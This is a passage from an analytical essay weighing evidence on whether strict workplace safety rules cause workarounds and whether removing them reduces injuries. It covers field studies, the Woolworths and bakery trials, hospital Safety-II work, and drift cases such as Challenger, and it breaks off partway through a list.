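Sometimes compliance was too much trouble. A mechanic who had moved his fire hoses and extinguishers to the next job remembered that he still had two bolts to grind in a hall full of gas pipes. Carrying everything back would have taken half an hour, so he posted a colleague as lookout and ground the bolts without the equipment. He knew this was dangerous, and Mascini blames him for it.

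In other cases workers had to choose between following the rules and keeping production going. Welding in the gas-cleaning section normally required a permit, fire extinguishers and a test for carbon monoxide. When a breakdown threatened production, an inspector said, the crew did only the gas test and could start within ten minutes. If a worker refused, supervisors did the job themselves or gave it to someone else, and some mocked the worker. Rules can also conflict with each other. In one case Mascini cites, the fire brigade told a Dutch bar owner to keep rubbish outside, while the refuse collectors said to keep it inside.

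But workers most often broke rules they considered "impossible", meaning too general, far-fetched or counterproductive. One repairman needed about half an hour to fetch the form and equipment for a weld that took two or three minutes. He instead used a fire hose that was already there, which he thought was just as safe.

Mascini saw that the workers might have got used to the danger, so he checked what their managers thought. The managers strongly opposed these violations, but some broke the same rules when they did the work themselves. A shipping supervisor told his staff always to turn off certain gas pipes but did not always do so himself, because he reckoned he had twenty minutes before the gas came back. This could mean that the rules were unnecessary, or that doing a job themselves gives people a false sense of control. Mascini could not tell which, and he accepts that both happen.

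His categories depend heavily on what the workers told him. The mechanic with the bolts and the repairman with the hose both wanted to avoid spending half an hour carrying fire equipment to a short job near gas. One described skipping the equipment as a risk, the other as safe. The repairman did at least have a hose, but a worker who wants to save half an hour also has a motive to believe the rule is foolish.

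### The road-maintenance company

Iszatt-White (2007), in *Catching them at it*, followed road crews at a British company with more than 40,000 employees. She interviewed managers, took the safety training, sat in on meetings and watched people work. Head-office engineers wrote general instructions for each type of task, and site foremen then decided how well these fitted local conditions. An escort accompanied her on motorways and large construction sites, and she warns that crews may have told her what they thought they ought to say. If anything, these limits would have hidden violations from her, but she still saw many.

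Many workarounds were trivial. Drivers leaving a depot mimed fastening a seat belt as they passed the checkpoint, then drove off without wearing it. Other cases involved rules that created a greater danger than the one they removed. The company had required hard hats on every site, even for workers who ran across three lanes of motorway traffic carrying signs and needed one hand to hold the hat on. It later granted exemptions, but the crews were still telling the story.

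Iszatt-White found that the value of a worker's own judgement depends on the type of risk. No procedure can stop a driver from having a heart attack and driving through a correctly laid row of cones, which killed two workers in one case. Crews protect themselves from such events by staying alert, but one site manager complained that the men now worried more about keeping their signs clean and upright than about the traffic.

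But experience misleads workers about the risks of deafness and vibration white finger, a painful condition caused by years of using power tools, because the harm appears so late. Men who had used drills for twenty years without trouble concluded that they were safe, carried on past the legal daily limit for vibration, and filled in their exposure records from memory at the end of the day. Iszatt-White thinks workers should put the rule before their own judgement for these risks.

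Even here, some violations had a practical cause. She saw men drilling without the anti-vibration gloves the company supplied. At a safety meeting on one site, a worker explained that the gloves got stuck in the grip of the tool, and the contract manager immediately arranged to test other combinations. The contracts with the lowest accident rates were those where workers raised problems like this and managers acted on them. That fits the New View, although well-run contracts probably differ from others in many ways besides their safety meetings.

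### The flight squadron

In *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* (2022), Boskeljon-Horst and three colleagues, including De Boer and Dekker, tried to quantify workarounds. They interviewed twelve members of a Dutch air force squadron with 55 staff and about thirty aircraft, asking what made their job difficult and how they dealt with it. The answers produced 33 scenarios, nearly all involving a conflict between following the rules and another goal: safety or security, productivity, or building expertise.

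In 22 scenarios the squadron had developed its own routine for dealing with the conflict. Requesting land for an exercise, for example, took at least two weeks of paperwork, so staff condensed the necessary information onto a single page. Twelve of the 22 routines broke a rule or guideline, and people outside the squadron could not see seven of those twelve.

| Effect of the squadron's 22 routines | Number |
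|---|---|
| Improved productivity | 19 |
| Improved expertise | 6 |
| Improved safety or security | 4 |
| Slightly increased the risk to safety or security | 4 |

These workarounds mostly helped people get more done, and their net effect on safety was about zero. By the researchers' count, three of the four routines that improved safety followed the rules, while three of the four that increased risk broke them. The sample is far too small to prove anything, but it doesn't support the idea that breaking rules made the squadron safer.

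Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that organisations handle such conflicts better when they combine the two models of rules. Their method cannot really show this, because they chose a squadron with a reputation for ingenuity, asked its members about difficulties, scored the results themselves from the members' accounts, and did not study a comparable unit under looser rules. They have better evidence that the squadron's routines went almost entirely unexamined. They found only one that anyone had tested for new risks and only one that the squadron had shared with other units.

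### Safety bureaucracy and safety clutter

Dekker's account of safety bureaucracy addresses why organisations have so many rules for people to work around. Besides outsourcing, he blames regulation, fear of liability and technology that makes it easy to monitor workers and store the results. He cites a count in which the number of safety statutes doubled between 1974 and 2008, while the number of regulations interpreting them increased a hundredfold. By 2001, aviation regulators were adding more than 200 policies, rules and guidance documents a year, although the accident rate had stopped falling. They never removed old ones because nobody knew which ones kept aircraft safe.

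Dekker accepts that bureaucracy saved many lives in the twentieth century, but he argues that more of it now brings little benefit and does some harm. Managers concentrate on what they can count, and workers lose the freedom to handle situations the rules don't cover. He also objects to the word "violation", arguing that a manager who uses it has already decided that the rule is right and will learn nothing from the person who broke it. He would rather managers saw workers as finishing the design of an imperfect procedure. This describes the repairman with the fire hose quite well but not the mechanic with the bolts, and a manager who assumes it from the start is also prejudging who is right.

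Some of Dekker's evidence is weaker than his conclusions. He cites a survey of construction experts who rated written safety plans, record-keeping and emergency planning among the least worthwhile measures, and infers that having them "makes no real safety difference", but the survey recorded opinions rather than injuries. He also cites a Finnish study of construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, which found a strong negative correlation ($r = -0.82$) between reported incidents and deaths. That is a good reason to distrust low incident counts, since people may be hiding bad news, but it does not show that strict rules cause people to hide it.

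Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish what an organisation does to manage safety from the prevention of injury. They argue that managing safety is largely a performance, which may prevent injuries but also has other purposes. Researchers call safety activity that adds nothing to safe operation "safety clutter". Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026), in *Safety clutter*, credit Rae and others with defining it in 2018 and identifying three ways it builds up: organisations duplicate activities, apply rules where the risk does not exist, and specify simple tasks in too much detail. Organisations can easily add a requirement after an accident, but removing one is hard and they seldom have occasion to do it.

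*Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people from Australian construction firms, clients, unions, regulators and other bodies. One contractor had nine audits in twenty days. A union representative complained of 32-page statements of how to do a job safely, and an employers' representative said that firms had added a short card for workers to fill in because they knew nobody read the long statements. A consultant said that such documents start small and grow because people add to them after every incident and nobody takes anything out. Managers also keep documents because they fear that a court will hold a deletion against them if somebody later gets hurt.

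Clutter can lead directly to workarounds. One contractor told Lim and colleagues that workers who expect to wait two days for a form to come back will be tempted to do a half-hour job without it. Clutter also takes safety staff away from the site. Another contractor sometimes spent 70% of the week on administration.

Raheemy and colleagues held focus groups with 29 American construction experts and spent about 200 hours on eleven building sites. They concluded that clutter is usually a wasteful feature of an activity rather than the whole activity. For example, a crew whose day began at 6:25 might hold three meetings and not start building until 9:25. The right response may be to keep one of the meetings.

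Clutter is hard to identify. By definition it does nothing for safety, but neither research team measured whether the activities people complained about prevented injuries, and both acknowledge the gap. Complaints are an uncertain guide when accidents are rare. If a permit prevents one serious fire in every 10,000 jobs, a welder who fills in 250 permits a year would be present for one prevented fire every forty years, on average, and would probably not recognise it. Nearly everyone who fills in the permit would see it as clutter, even though it is valuable.

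### Is strictness the cause?

People clearly do work around strict rules, but the field studies do not show that strictness is the cause, because none of them compared a strict regime with a looser one for the same work. The workarounds could come from bad rules, production pressure or weak enforcement, and there is evidence for each.

Bad rules are common. Reason reports that bad procedures lay behind nearly 70% of human performance problems in the nuclear industry. But he includes procedures that workers could not find and tasks for which nobody had written one, and these cases call for more or better rules. At a large English petrochemical plant, 56% of operators and 51% of managers used unofficial notes on how to do their jobs. Some workers there said they departed from procedures because they could not get the job done otherwise, which fits the New View's cycle. Others did not know the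 procedure existed or assumed they already knew what it said.

Production pressure explains one of Iszatt-White's cases, in which a foreman developed white finger after using a chainsaw for too many hours to bring a tree-clearing contract back on schedule. He knew the exposure limit, and nobody ordered him to break it. His managers praised him for catching up, although they knew the site had one saw operator for work that needed many more. The limit was good and easy to understand, and loosening it would only have injured him sooner.

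The best evidence on enforcement comes from a study Reason describes, in which researchers tried to predict which of 182 operators on a North Sea platform would break rules. Four factors explained 64% of the variation between people: whether they expected to break rules, whether they saw opportunities for a quicker method, how confident they were in their own skill, and how well managers had planned the work. A model based on supervision and punishment explained only 20%, and adding it to the four factors raised the total to 67%. Reason infers that catching and punishing violators would bring only marginal improvement.

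That inference is too strong. The overlap between the two models is

$$64 + 20 - 67 = 17 \text{ percentage points,}$$

so most of what supervision and punishment could explain was also part of what the four factors explained. Workers may expect to break rules partly because they expect nobody to stop them. Asking people whether they expect to break rules is also close to asking about the behaviour that the researchers wanted to predict. And because all 182 operators worked on the same platform, presumably under much the same rules, the study could not show what would happen if the platform became stricter or more lenient.

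Strictness probably contributes to workarounds in two ways, one of which is the number of rules. Suppose each rule suits 99% of the jobs it covers, and misfits occur independently. If ten rules apply to a job, all of them will suit it about 90% of the time ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$). If fifty apply, all of them will suit it only about 61% of the time ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$), so workers will meet at least one unsuitable rule in roughly two jobs out of five. A set of rules can therefore be unworkable even if each rule is good by itself. Real rules do not misfit independently, so the exact figures mean little, but an organisation that reviews its rules one at a time will miss this combined effect.

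Strict regimes also produce workarounds through secrecy. Workers who expect punishment have a reason to hide what they do, as the mechanic did when he posted a lookout. Supervisors who have allowed a departure have a reason to hide it, too. The rule then stays as it is, because the people who could change it never hear that it does not work. This part of the New View's argument seems the best supported. Bad rules and production pressure can create workarounds even without strict enforcement, but a regime that punishes every departure makes them much harder to find and correct.

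But several of these workplaces were strict mainly on paper. The road company had a legal limit on vibration but accepted records that workers had estimated at the end of the day. The coke factory required permits until production was in trouble. Managers in both places enforced rules only when compliance was easy, which left workers with the paperwork and much of the risk. If the road company had enforced the vibration limit against its own managers, it would have had to hire more saw operators or accept a later finish, and the foreman would have had no reason to exceed the limit.

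## What happened when organisations removed rules

Hardly any organisations have tested the New View's advice by removing rules in some workplaces, keeping them in others and comparing injuries. The closest attempts were in the shops of an Australian supermarket chain and a German bakery chain. Most of the other evidence comes from hospitals, which have usually added Safety-II methods without removing any rules.

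### Thirty supermarkets

The Australian trial began with a talk by Dekker to safety specialists and managers. According to Michelle Oberg's *The Woolworths Project*, most of them objected that accidents happen because employees don't do what they are told. But a member of the national safety team at Woolworths, one of Australia's largest supermarket chains, asked why the company couldn't try the idea. Its injury figures had not improved for five years. Oberg, a doctoral student whom Dekker supervised at Griffith University, then ran the trial for twelve months from September 2015.

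The trial covered 30 stores in and around Brisbane, split into three groups of ten. The control stores carried on as before. In the other 20, managers could drop every safety rule, procedure and form that state or federal law did not require. Ten of these stores also took part in three workshops on Safety Differently and had help managing the change.

Removing the rules mostly meant abandoning the "safety pack", a monthly bundle of department checklists, topics for team talks and legally required tasks such as fire evacuation. Nineteen of the 20 stores stopped using it. They still had to obey the law, including the duty to report incidents.

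Oberg compared each group's lost-time injuries, those serious enough to keep someone off work, with the year before. She reports a significant fall in only one group:

| | No workshops | Workshops |
|---|---|---|
| **Company rules kept** | 10 stores, no significant fall reported | No stores |
| **Company rules removed** | 10 stores, no significant fall reported | 10 stores, significant fall (p = .03, d = .86) |

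The p-value means that if nothing had really changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. The effect size, d, is the fall measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely the figures vary. Researchers usually call a d above 0.8 large.

Removing the rules did not significantly reduce injuries by itself, and Oberg reports no increase either. Because no store held workshops while keeping its rules, the trial cannot show whether removing the rules contributed to the improvement or the workshops alone produced it.

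The sample is also small. If the effect size comes from before-and-after differences in ten stores, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.6, or from almost no effect to a very large one. A significant fall in one group and a non-significant result in another does not prove that the groups differ, since the second may have narrowly missed the threshold for significance.

Oberg does not mention assigning stores at random, and they appear to have been grouped by area. The workshop stores include Browns Plains, Park Ridge and Jimboomba, on the southern edge of the city, while several of the stores that only dropped their rules are in older suburbs closer to the centre, such as Annerley and Moorooka. A new area manager or a change in local staffing could therefore have affected most of the stores in one group. If so, the trial is closer to a comparison of three districts than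 of thirty independent stores.

Oberg considers two other explanations for the fall. One is that the workshop stores improved because they received more attention. She answers that the researchers carried out the same activities in every group, so attention should have helped all of them. That is a good answer for the surveys, observations and weekly emails, but only one group had the three workshops, which gave its stores a lot of extra attention.

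The company's safety specialists also gave stores in both trial groups more coaching than their normal duties required, and the stores believed that head office was acting on their requests faster. One store reported that its box cutters were badly made and got to try different knives. Better knives may well prevent cuts, but a company can supply them without removing any rules.

The other explanation is that the workshop stores stopped reporting some of their injuries. Oberg accepts that this is plausible but says no such change was noticeable during the year. She describes no check that would have revealed one, such as comparing injury reports with compensation claims. One commenter complained to her that incidents could reduce people's bonuses. If the bonus scheme applied to every store in both years, it cannot by itself explain a fall in one group. But managers who had spent a year learning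 to take ownership of safety had a further reason to want good figures.

The survey results favour the New View more. Employees in the workshop stores felt significantly more in control of safety than those in the other two groups, and employees in both trial groups rated their managers higher at empowering people. But Oberg surveyed staff only halfway through the trial and at the end, so the stores may have differed from the start.

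Woolworths paid for Oberg's scholarship, and her supervisor had founded the movement whose ideas she was testing. These ties make outside review more important, though they don't make the result wrong. In 2017 the notes to a podcast interview with Oberg, Safety on Tap's *The evidence is in less safety probably is more safety*, described her doctorate as almost complete. No thesis or journal article on the trial seems to have followed, so its main result still rests on a short report written for the company.

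Oberg concluded that the trial probably caused the fall, though she could not prove it. She advised Woolworths to slim down the safety pack, keep the parts that get staff talking about safety, move the legal tasks into an existing self-audit and offer the workshops to more stores. These changes were milder than taking the rules away, the subject of the original question.

### Two checklists in a bakery chain

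The German experiment had a much stronger design, although it was not about safety. For *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2026) worked with a bakery chain of 145 stores whose staff had to record a great deal, from when they took bread out of the oven to whether they had smiled at customers. The researchers asked workers and managers how much time each checklist took and how useful it was. The firm then removed two of the worst-rated checklists, the "operational checklist" and the "daily protocol", from a randomly chosen half of its stores.

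Removing the rules raised sales by an estimated 2.7%. The researchers found no increase in wasted or stolen food, and undercover shoppers scored the service no lower. Sales rose by similar amounts at busy and quiet times, which is one reason to doubt that the gain came from staff having more time to serve customers. Staff in the affected stores reported more trust and commitment, and the researchers think this mattered more than any extra time.

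The effect on sales differed sharply between stores. Before the random draw, the researchers asked regional managers to predict in which of their stores the change would work, and the managers picked about half. Sales later rose by 5% in those stores and not at all in the others. Staff experience and team size did not consistently predict which stores would benefit, so the regional managers knew something that was not in the personnel records. When they explained why they expected success, they mentioned in about two-thirds of cases that the store had few problems.

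Removing checklists made store managers, who had filled in many of them, much less likely to leave, but made workers without vocational training more likely to leave. Friebel and colleagues suggest that unskilled workers may benefit from the structure checklists provide, which fits what Hale and Borys found about novices.

Afterwards the firm dropped the operational checklist everywhere, because people found it demeaning, but brought back the daily protocol, which helped staff coordinate production. That was a reasonable judgement, but the experiment could not confirm it. The treated stores had lost both at the same time, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from removing each one.

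The bakery experiment is good evidence that some controls do more harm than good, and that the people who work under them can help identify which. It is much weaker evidence for removing rules wholesale, since the firm removed only two checklists, which it had picked because staff thought them nearly useless. Friebel and colleagues point out that most earlier field experiments found benefits from monitoring. In one, telling call-centre workers that the company would check more of their calls reduced the number of suspected bad calls. The bakery study also did not measure injuries, so it can't show whether the checklists had been preventing burns.

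### Cooper's charge

Neither trial refutes Cooper, who wrote in 2020 that no peer-reviewed study shows New View methods reducing injuries. He cites Patriarca and colleagues, who reviewed 472 publications on resilience engineering and reported none that demonstrated an effect on safety performance. In a smaller review of 46 works on safety management, Pillay concluded that quantitative studies of its usefulness were "entirely missing". Cooper therefore asks the movement's academics to publish the results of their field studies.

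Cooper also argues that even if improvements appeared, they would be hard to credit to the New View, because he thinks its methods are all Safety-I methods under other names. For example, Human and Organizational Performance recommends briefings before a job, pauses during it and audits of whether people follow procedures, all of which safety managers already used. The Woolworths trial illustrates the difficulty, because replacing a faulty knife is a very traditional safety measure.

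Cooper is less convincing when he tries to show that the New View is dangerous. He points to deep-sea fishing, where skippers decide alone whether to stay out in bad weather and often keep fishing as conditions worsen, and to a study in which fatal incident rates were about half as high where formal safety structures existed. He calls this the clearest available contrast between the two philosophies in action. But the skippers had not adopted any philosophy of safety. They were under pressure to bring home a catch, and nobody had trained them to discuss risks or speak up about them. The example is a fair warning about giving people discretion when their income depends on taking risks, but it has little bearing on a firm that trains and supports its staff.

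One possible reply to Cooper is that conventional safety management lacks good evidence too. In *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) reviewed 100 studies of 120 attempts to prevent workplace accidents. They found that engineering controls, such as machine guards or removing the hazard, worked best, especially when they protected people without anyone having to decide to use them. Measures aimed at groups or whole organisations did better than those aimed at individual workers. The evidence for audits, certification systems, administrative controls and behaviour-based safety was limited or insufficient.

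This is awkward for both sides. There is little evidence for much of the paperwork that Dekker attacks, but there is also little for behaviour-based safety, in which workers observe and score each other's conduct. Cooper considers it one of the most successful approaches in the field's history. The review does not support removing rules in general, though. Dyreborg and colleagues found that legislation helped to prevent accidents and that enforcement worked fairly consistently, even if the effects were modest. Woolworths left these legal rules in place in all 30 stores. The researchers stopped searching for studies in July 2015, two months before the Woolworths trial started, so their review provides little evidence about the New View itself.

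The weakness of the rival evidence does not support the New View. A firm that replaces an audit with a workshop, neither of which has been proven to improve safety, may save some paperwork, but it still doesn't know whether its staff are safer.

Cooper suggests comparing more than thirty firms that have adopted the New View with similar firms that have not, over several years before and after the change. A large chain could also run a randomised trial in its own stores. Suppose that an average store has two lost-time injuries a year, that injuries happen independently, and that a new approach would reduce them by a quarter, to 1.5. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need

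$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (2 + 1.5)}{(2 - 1.5)^2} \approx 110 \text{ stores.}$$

Woolworths has about 1,000 supermarkets, so it could have run such a trial in a single year. A trial with ten stores per group could reliably detect only a very large effect.

### Hospitals

Researchers sympathetic to Safety-II have made some of the same complaints as Cooper. In *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, Verhagen, De Vos and colleagues (2022) found few examples of Safety-II interventions that had been successfully developed, tested and evaluated.

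Verhagen and colleagues say hospitals have little guidance on when to use Safety-II and when to stick with familiar methods. They suggest standard routines and checklists for repeatable work, such as a specialised clinic that performs one operation many times, and more flexibility for patients with several illnesses who need several teams. Someone still has to decide which kind of work a task is, and many tasks are a mixture.

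Another obstacle is that FRAM offers an analyst little help in deciding what to do about the variability it reveals. Hollnagel's advice to "dampen" variability that is getting out of hand tends to lead back to constraining what people do, which Safety-II set out to avoid.

Hospitals also lack the time to study ordinary work, which offers an almost unlimited number of cases. They already struggle to investigate all their adverse events, and regulators expect them to concentrate on those. Verhagen and colleagues propose extending existing investigations rather than starting new ones. For example, a team investigating an infusion error could ask what was ordinary about the case as well as what was unusual, and doctors who meet to discuss deaths and complications could also discuss some patients who recovered as expected.

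Verhagen and colleagues find it paradoxical to judge Safety-II by counting adverse events, since its supporters reject the definition of safety as the absence of such events. They would prefer to assess whether an organisation is getting better at learning, anticipating and responding, perhaps with the portfolios that teachers use to assess professional skills. This would tell a hospital something useful, but the hospital would still need to count harm, because patients care about a ward's ability to respond only if it helps keep them alive. Since 1994, Australian construction firms have used "positive performance indicators", which track what a firm does to manage safety, but Cooper reports that researchers have rarely found reliable links between these and injuries.

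Verhagen and colleagues also suggest that some well-known successes may already be evidence for Safety-II. The Michigan Keystone project reduced bloodstream infections from catheters with a checklist, a supply cart and more authority for nurses. A Safety-I reader would credit the checklist, but Verhagen and colleagues point out that teams had to adapt it to their own wards, which brought work-as-imagined closer to work-as-done. Both accounts could be partly right, but if a checklist's success counts as evidence for Safety-II, it is hard to think of a result that would count against it. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare wards that adapted the checklist with wards that used it unchanged.

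Later studies have described tools for learning from success but provided little evidence of their results. Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare*, screened 5,298 records and found 22 articles describing 16 such tools. Five of the articles contained no empirical study. Most of the others reported staff opinions of the tool, which were generally favourable. In one survey, 93% agreed that reporting colleagues' excellent work could improve morale. Few of the studies examined what happened to patients.

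Two British studies in the review did measure something closer to patient care:

- Staff on an acute medical unit chose a "save of the month", worked out why the patient's care had gone well and tried to make those factors more reliable. The rate of cardiac arrests fell by more than half.
- A children's intensive care unit sent staff a personal report of praise when they prescribed antibiotics to a gold standard or gave new ones on time. Use of antimicrobial drugs fell by 6.5%, and use of meropenem, a powerful antibiotic, fell by 17.6%.

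Birkeli and colleagues rate both studies as high quality, but each comes from a single unit, where other changes over the same period could have contributed to the results. The antibiotic study is also weak evidence for loosening rules, because staff earned praise by meeting a standard. It is better evidence that managers can get compliance with praise instead of punishment, which would be valuable even if no rules were loosened.

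Other results are weaker. *Experience of learning from everyday work in daily safety huddles* (2022) evaluated short daily conversations in which Swedish hospital staff discussed what had gone well. Birkeli and colleagues report that most comparisons showed no change in safety culture, and that the results could be biased because many staff may not have answered the survey. Kojima, Kinoshita and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of improvement measures in reducing interruptions in a Japanese hospital pharmacy*, used resilience engineering to reduce interruptions. Fewer interruptions probably mean fewer mistakes with medicines, but that needs its own evidence.

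The emergency-department study that found FRAM ill-suited to diagnosis had more success with watching how different doctors worked. According to *A Safety-II approach to learn from practice variation in the diagnostic process*, staff readily adopted the resulting changes, and other specialties copied some of them. People are more likely to follow a practice that their own colleagues have developed than rules that exist mainly on paper. However, this uptake does not show whether patients received more accurate diagnoses.

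Cooper's criticism therefore needs only a small change. Some published studies now link learning from success to better clinical figures, but there is still no good controlled evidence that a New View programme reduces injuries at work. None of the hospital studies tested what happens when an organisation removes its rules.

### From shops to catastrophes

Most injuries in a supermarket are cuts, strains and falls. They happen often enough for staff to notice what causes them, so a manager who drops a useful rule may discover the mistake within months, whereas refinery managers who drop a useful rule about gas testing may not discover theirs until an explosion twenty years later.

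Even supermarkets have rare, deadly hazards, and the Woolworths trial could not have measured them. *Woolworths to cut bonuses for managers after deaths*, a report by the news agency AAP, covers two deaths involving equipment. The chief executive said they were the only deaths he could remember in ten years with the company. He may have been thinking only of workers. In 2016 a truck ran over and killed a man in a shopping centre loading dock in the Northern Territory, and the authorities charged Woolworths with failing in its safety duty.

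Suppose the company has three deaths every ten years across 1,000 supermarkets. The expected number of deaths in the 20 stores that dropped their rules would be 0.006 a year. If dropping the rules had made deaths ten times as likely, the expected number would still be only 0.06, and there would be about a 94% chance of no deaths during the trial. A twelve-month trial would also miss any drift in working practices that takes years to become dangerous.

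The company responded to these deaths mainly with physical changes. It stopped using the pallet-stacker involved in one of them and reviewed its other equipment. After the loading-dock death, it committed $1.6 million to upgrading the docks at all its stores in the Territory to control traffic better, according to NT WorkSafe's *Woolworths commits $1.8 million to prevent further pedestrian incidents*. Dyreborg and colleagues found engineering controls of this kind most effective, and the protection they give doesn't depend on the store manager having attended a workshop.

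The bakery's regional managers could predict where removing checklists would work because they visited the stores, knew the teams and saw problems regularly. Their success is also weak evidence that managers can predict catastrophes. A refinery manager may know equally well which crews are tidy and punctual, but has probably never seen a major explosion and so has had no chance to learn which crews are likely to cause one.

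Evidence from high-hazard industries comes mainly from disaster inquiries, which cannot provide a fair comparison because they leave out operations that avoided disaster. Cooper cites the American commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, which found that BP's operations lacked an effective safety management system, and notes that the offshore industry had lobbied successfully against a legal requirement to have one. One disaster cannot show how much difference such a system would have made, but it is closer to the relevant risk than the supermarket evidence is.

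A refinery could still copy the bakery's method for some of its paperwork, such as duplicate meeting records or a card that nobody reads. Its managers could ask staff which forms are useless, drop two of them for half the site's crews and compare the results. The method would not work for the permit to weld near a gas line, because a year is far too short to show a difference.

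## Can tolerated deviation wear away hard limits?

A refinery can stop following its gas-testing rule without anyone deciding to drop it. A crew skips the test once to restart production, nothing happens, and a few years later people skip it whenever they are busy. Safety researchers call this "drift", a gradual movement of practice towards or past a safe boundary through steps that each look reasonable. Critics of the New View worry that an organisation that welcomes local adjustments will drift more easily and eventually cross a hard limit, a boundary meant to hold whatever the local reasons for crossing it.

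### The Challenger launch

The best-known study of drift concerns an organisation that was following its own rules. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The O-rings, rubber-like seals in the joints of its booster rockets, had failed, and hot gas burned through. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* gives the temperature at liftoff as 36°F (about 2°C), colder than at any earlier shuttle launch. The night before, engineers from the company that made the boosters had objected to launching in the cold, but managers at NASA, the American space agency, went ahead.

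A presidential commission blamed the Challenger accident on schedule pressure, broken rules and managers who kept the engineers' objections from their superiors. The sociologist Diane Vaughan took up the case because it looked like a clear example of misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes closely examining the three most controversial alleged rule violations. In the thirteenth month of the project, she discovered that in each case people had done what NASA's rules required. For example, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the commissioners took NASA's "waivers" to mean that managers had recklessly waived requirements, when a waiver was a formal procedure. Vaughan concluded that the accident resulted from a mistake, not misconduct.

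She called the process behind the mistake the normalisation of deviance. Shuttles had been coming back with damaged O-rings for years. Each time, NASA acknowledged the danger, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and flew again. According to a summary of her account by Psych Safety, a website that summarises safety research, engineers came to accept erosion beyond the design expectation because the missions survived it. They also compared new damage with what the last review had accepted, so the standard moved a little with each review and nobody noticed how far it had moved overall.

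Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss are still consistent with a loss rate as high as about 12%. That figure assumes that conditions stay the same, but they were different on the morning of the launch.

The people at NASA were complying, and official decisions moved the limit itself. The case therefore does not support a simple call for more compliance.

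### The critics' argument

Leveson comes closest to stating the general argument, and others supply parts of it. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion:

- **Luck:** most departures from a safe practice do no harm on the day.
- **Resetting:** after each success, people treat the new practice as normal and judge the next departure against it.
- **Direction:** cost and workload push practice mainly one way, towards less safety.
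- **Blindness:** the people doing the work cannot see how much margin is left.
- **Conclusion:** an organisation that tolerates local adjustments will sooner or later cross its hard limits.

Because accidents are rare, people can deviate from a limit many times and avoid an accident by luck. Challenger illustrates how tolerated deviation can reset the limit itself. In her 2026 paper, Leveson adds that people often find a safety boundary only by crossing it, and that even then they may learn nothing, because crossing it does not always cause an accident.

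The premise about direction comes from Jens Rasmussen, the Danish engineer who helped found the school from which Hollnagel's ideas developed. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) pictures work as a space with three boundaries, beyond which the firm goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unbearable or performance is no longer safe. Within this space people keep trying small changes, which he compares to the random jiggling of particles in a liquid. Managers push work away from bankruptcy, and workers' preference for less effort pushes it away from overload, so on balance the changes move towards the safety boundary. Safety campaigns counter this movement with varying success.

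Leveson describes these pressures in American outpatient surgery, where hospitals perform increasingly complex operations because doing so is cheaper than admitting the patient. To manage the risk, they have added minimum staffing ratios, pauses to check details before a procedure, and checklists. These controls slow the work, and doctors and nurses often waive them to keep patients moving. Outpatient units also close at a fixed hour, which adds to the rush late in the day.

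Rasmussen's example of blindness is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. He traces the accident to decisions by people in different places at different times. A shipyard added heavy equipment, truck companies overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers. Operations managers moved the ship to Zeebrugge, which changed the docking procedure, and pressed the crew for time. Each was trying to save money or time in one part of the business. None could judge how much safety margin remained, because that depended on how far the others' decisions had already reduced it.

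### How quickly a margin can disappear

A hypothetical calculation shows why small steps matter. Suppose each accepted deviation cuts the safety margin by 5% of what is left. After 14 deviations the remaining share is

$$0.95^{14} \approx 0.49,$$

so the margin has halved. A reviewer who compares each new practice with the previous one will only ever see a 5% change. One who compares it with the original standard, and refuses anything more than 10% below it, will block the third deviation, because $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$.

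Risk can rise much faster than the margin shrinks. Suppose the loads on a part follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and the margin, meaning the gap between the average load and the load that breaks the part, starts at four standard deviations.

| Accepted deviations | Margin left | Chance that one use breaks the part | Chance of 100 uses without a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 in 32,000 | 99.7% |
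| 7 | 70% | 1 in 380 | 77% |
| 14 | 49% | 1 in 39 | 8% |

After seven deviations, the part is more than 80 times as likely to break as it was at the start, but most crews that use it 100 times will see nothing wrong. The margin has nearly halved by the time failures are common enough to notice.

But the calculation assumes that every change cuts the margin, and its result depends almost entirely on that assumption. If seven of the 14 changes cut the margin by 5% and the other seven raised it by 5%, about 98% of the margin would remain. In the Dutch air force squadron, as many local routines improved safety as reduced it, which is evidence against a strong tendency for changes to reduce safety. However, this evidence rests on the squadron members' own accounts, and people who cannot see the margin are poor judges of whether a routine is using it up.

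How researchers find examples of drift is also a problem. Rasmussen cites court reports on the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, and argues that organisations had migrated towards each accident under pressure to cut costs. An investigator who works backwards from a disaster will nearly always find a series of small compromises. Other organisations may have made similar compromises, noticed them and recovered, but court reports don't cover those cases.

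*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a simulation that reproduces the drift Rasmussen predicted. The simulation is a useful check that the forces he describes can produce drift, but it cannot show how strong they are in a real refinery, because the modellers chose their strength.

If the pressure is mostly in one direction and nobody compares practice with a fixed standard, a tolerant organisation can therefore cross a limit without anyone meaning to, and its own record will give little warning. The premises do not show that tolerant organisations will sooner or later cross their limits.

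### When others rely on the rule

A worker who drifts from a procedure may endanger people who assume everyone still follows it. Scott Snook developed this idea from a 1994 incident in which American fighter jets shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 peacekeepers. He called the problem practical drift, the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures."

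Leemann (2011), in *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, explains Snook's model to safety managers as a cycle with four stages:

1. Planners write strict rules for the worst case, in which what one unit does immediately affects the others.
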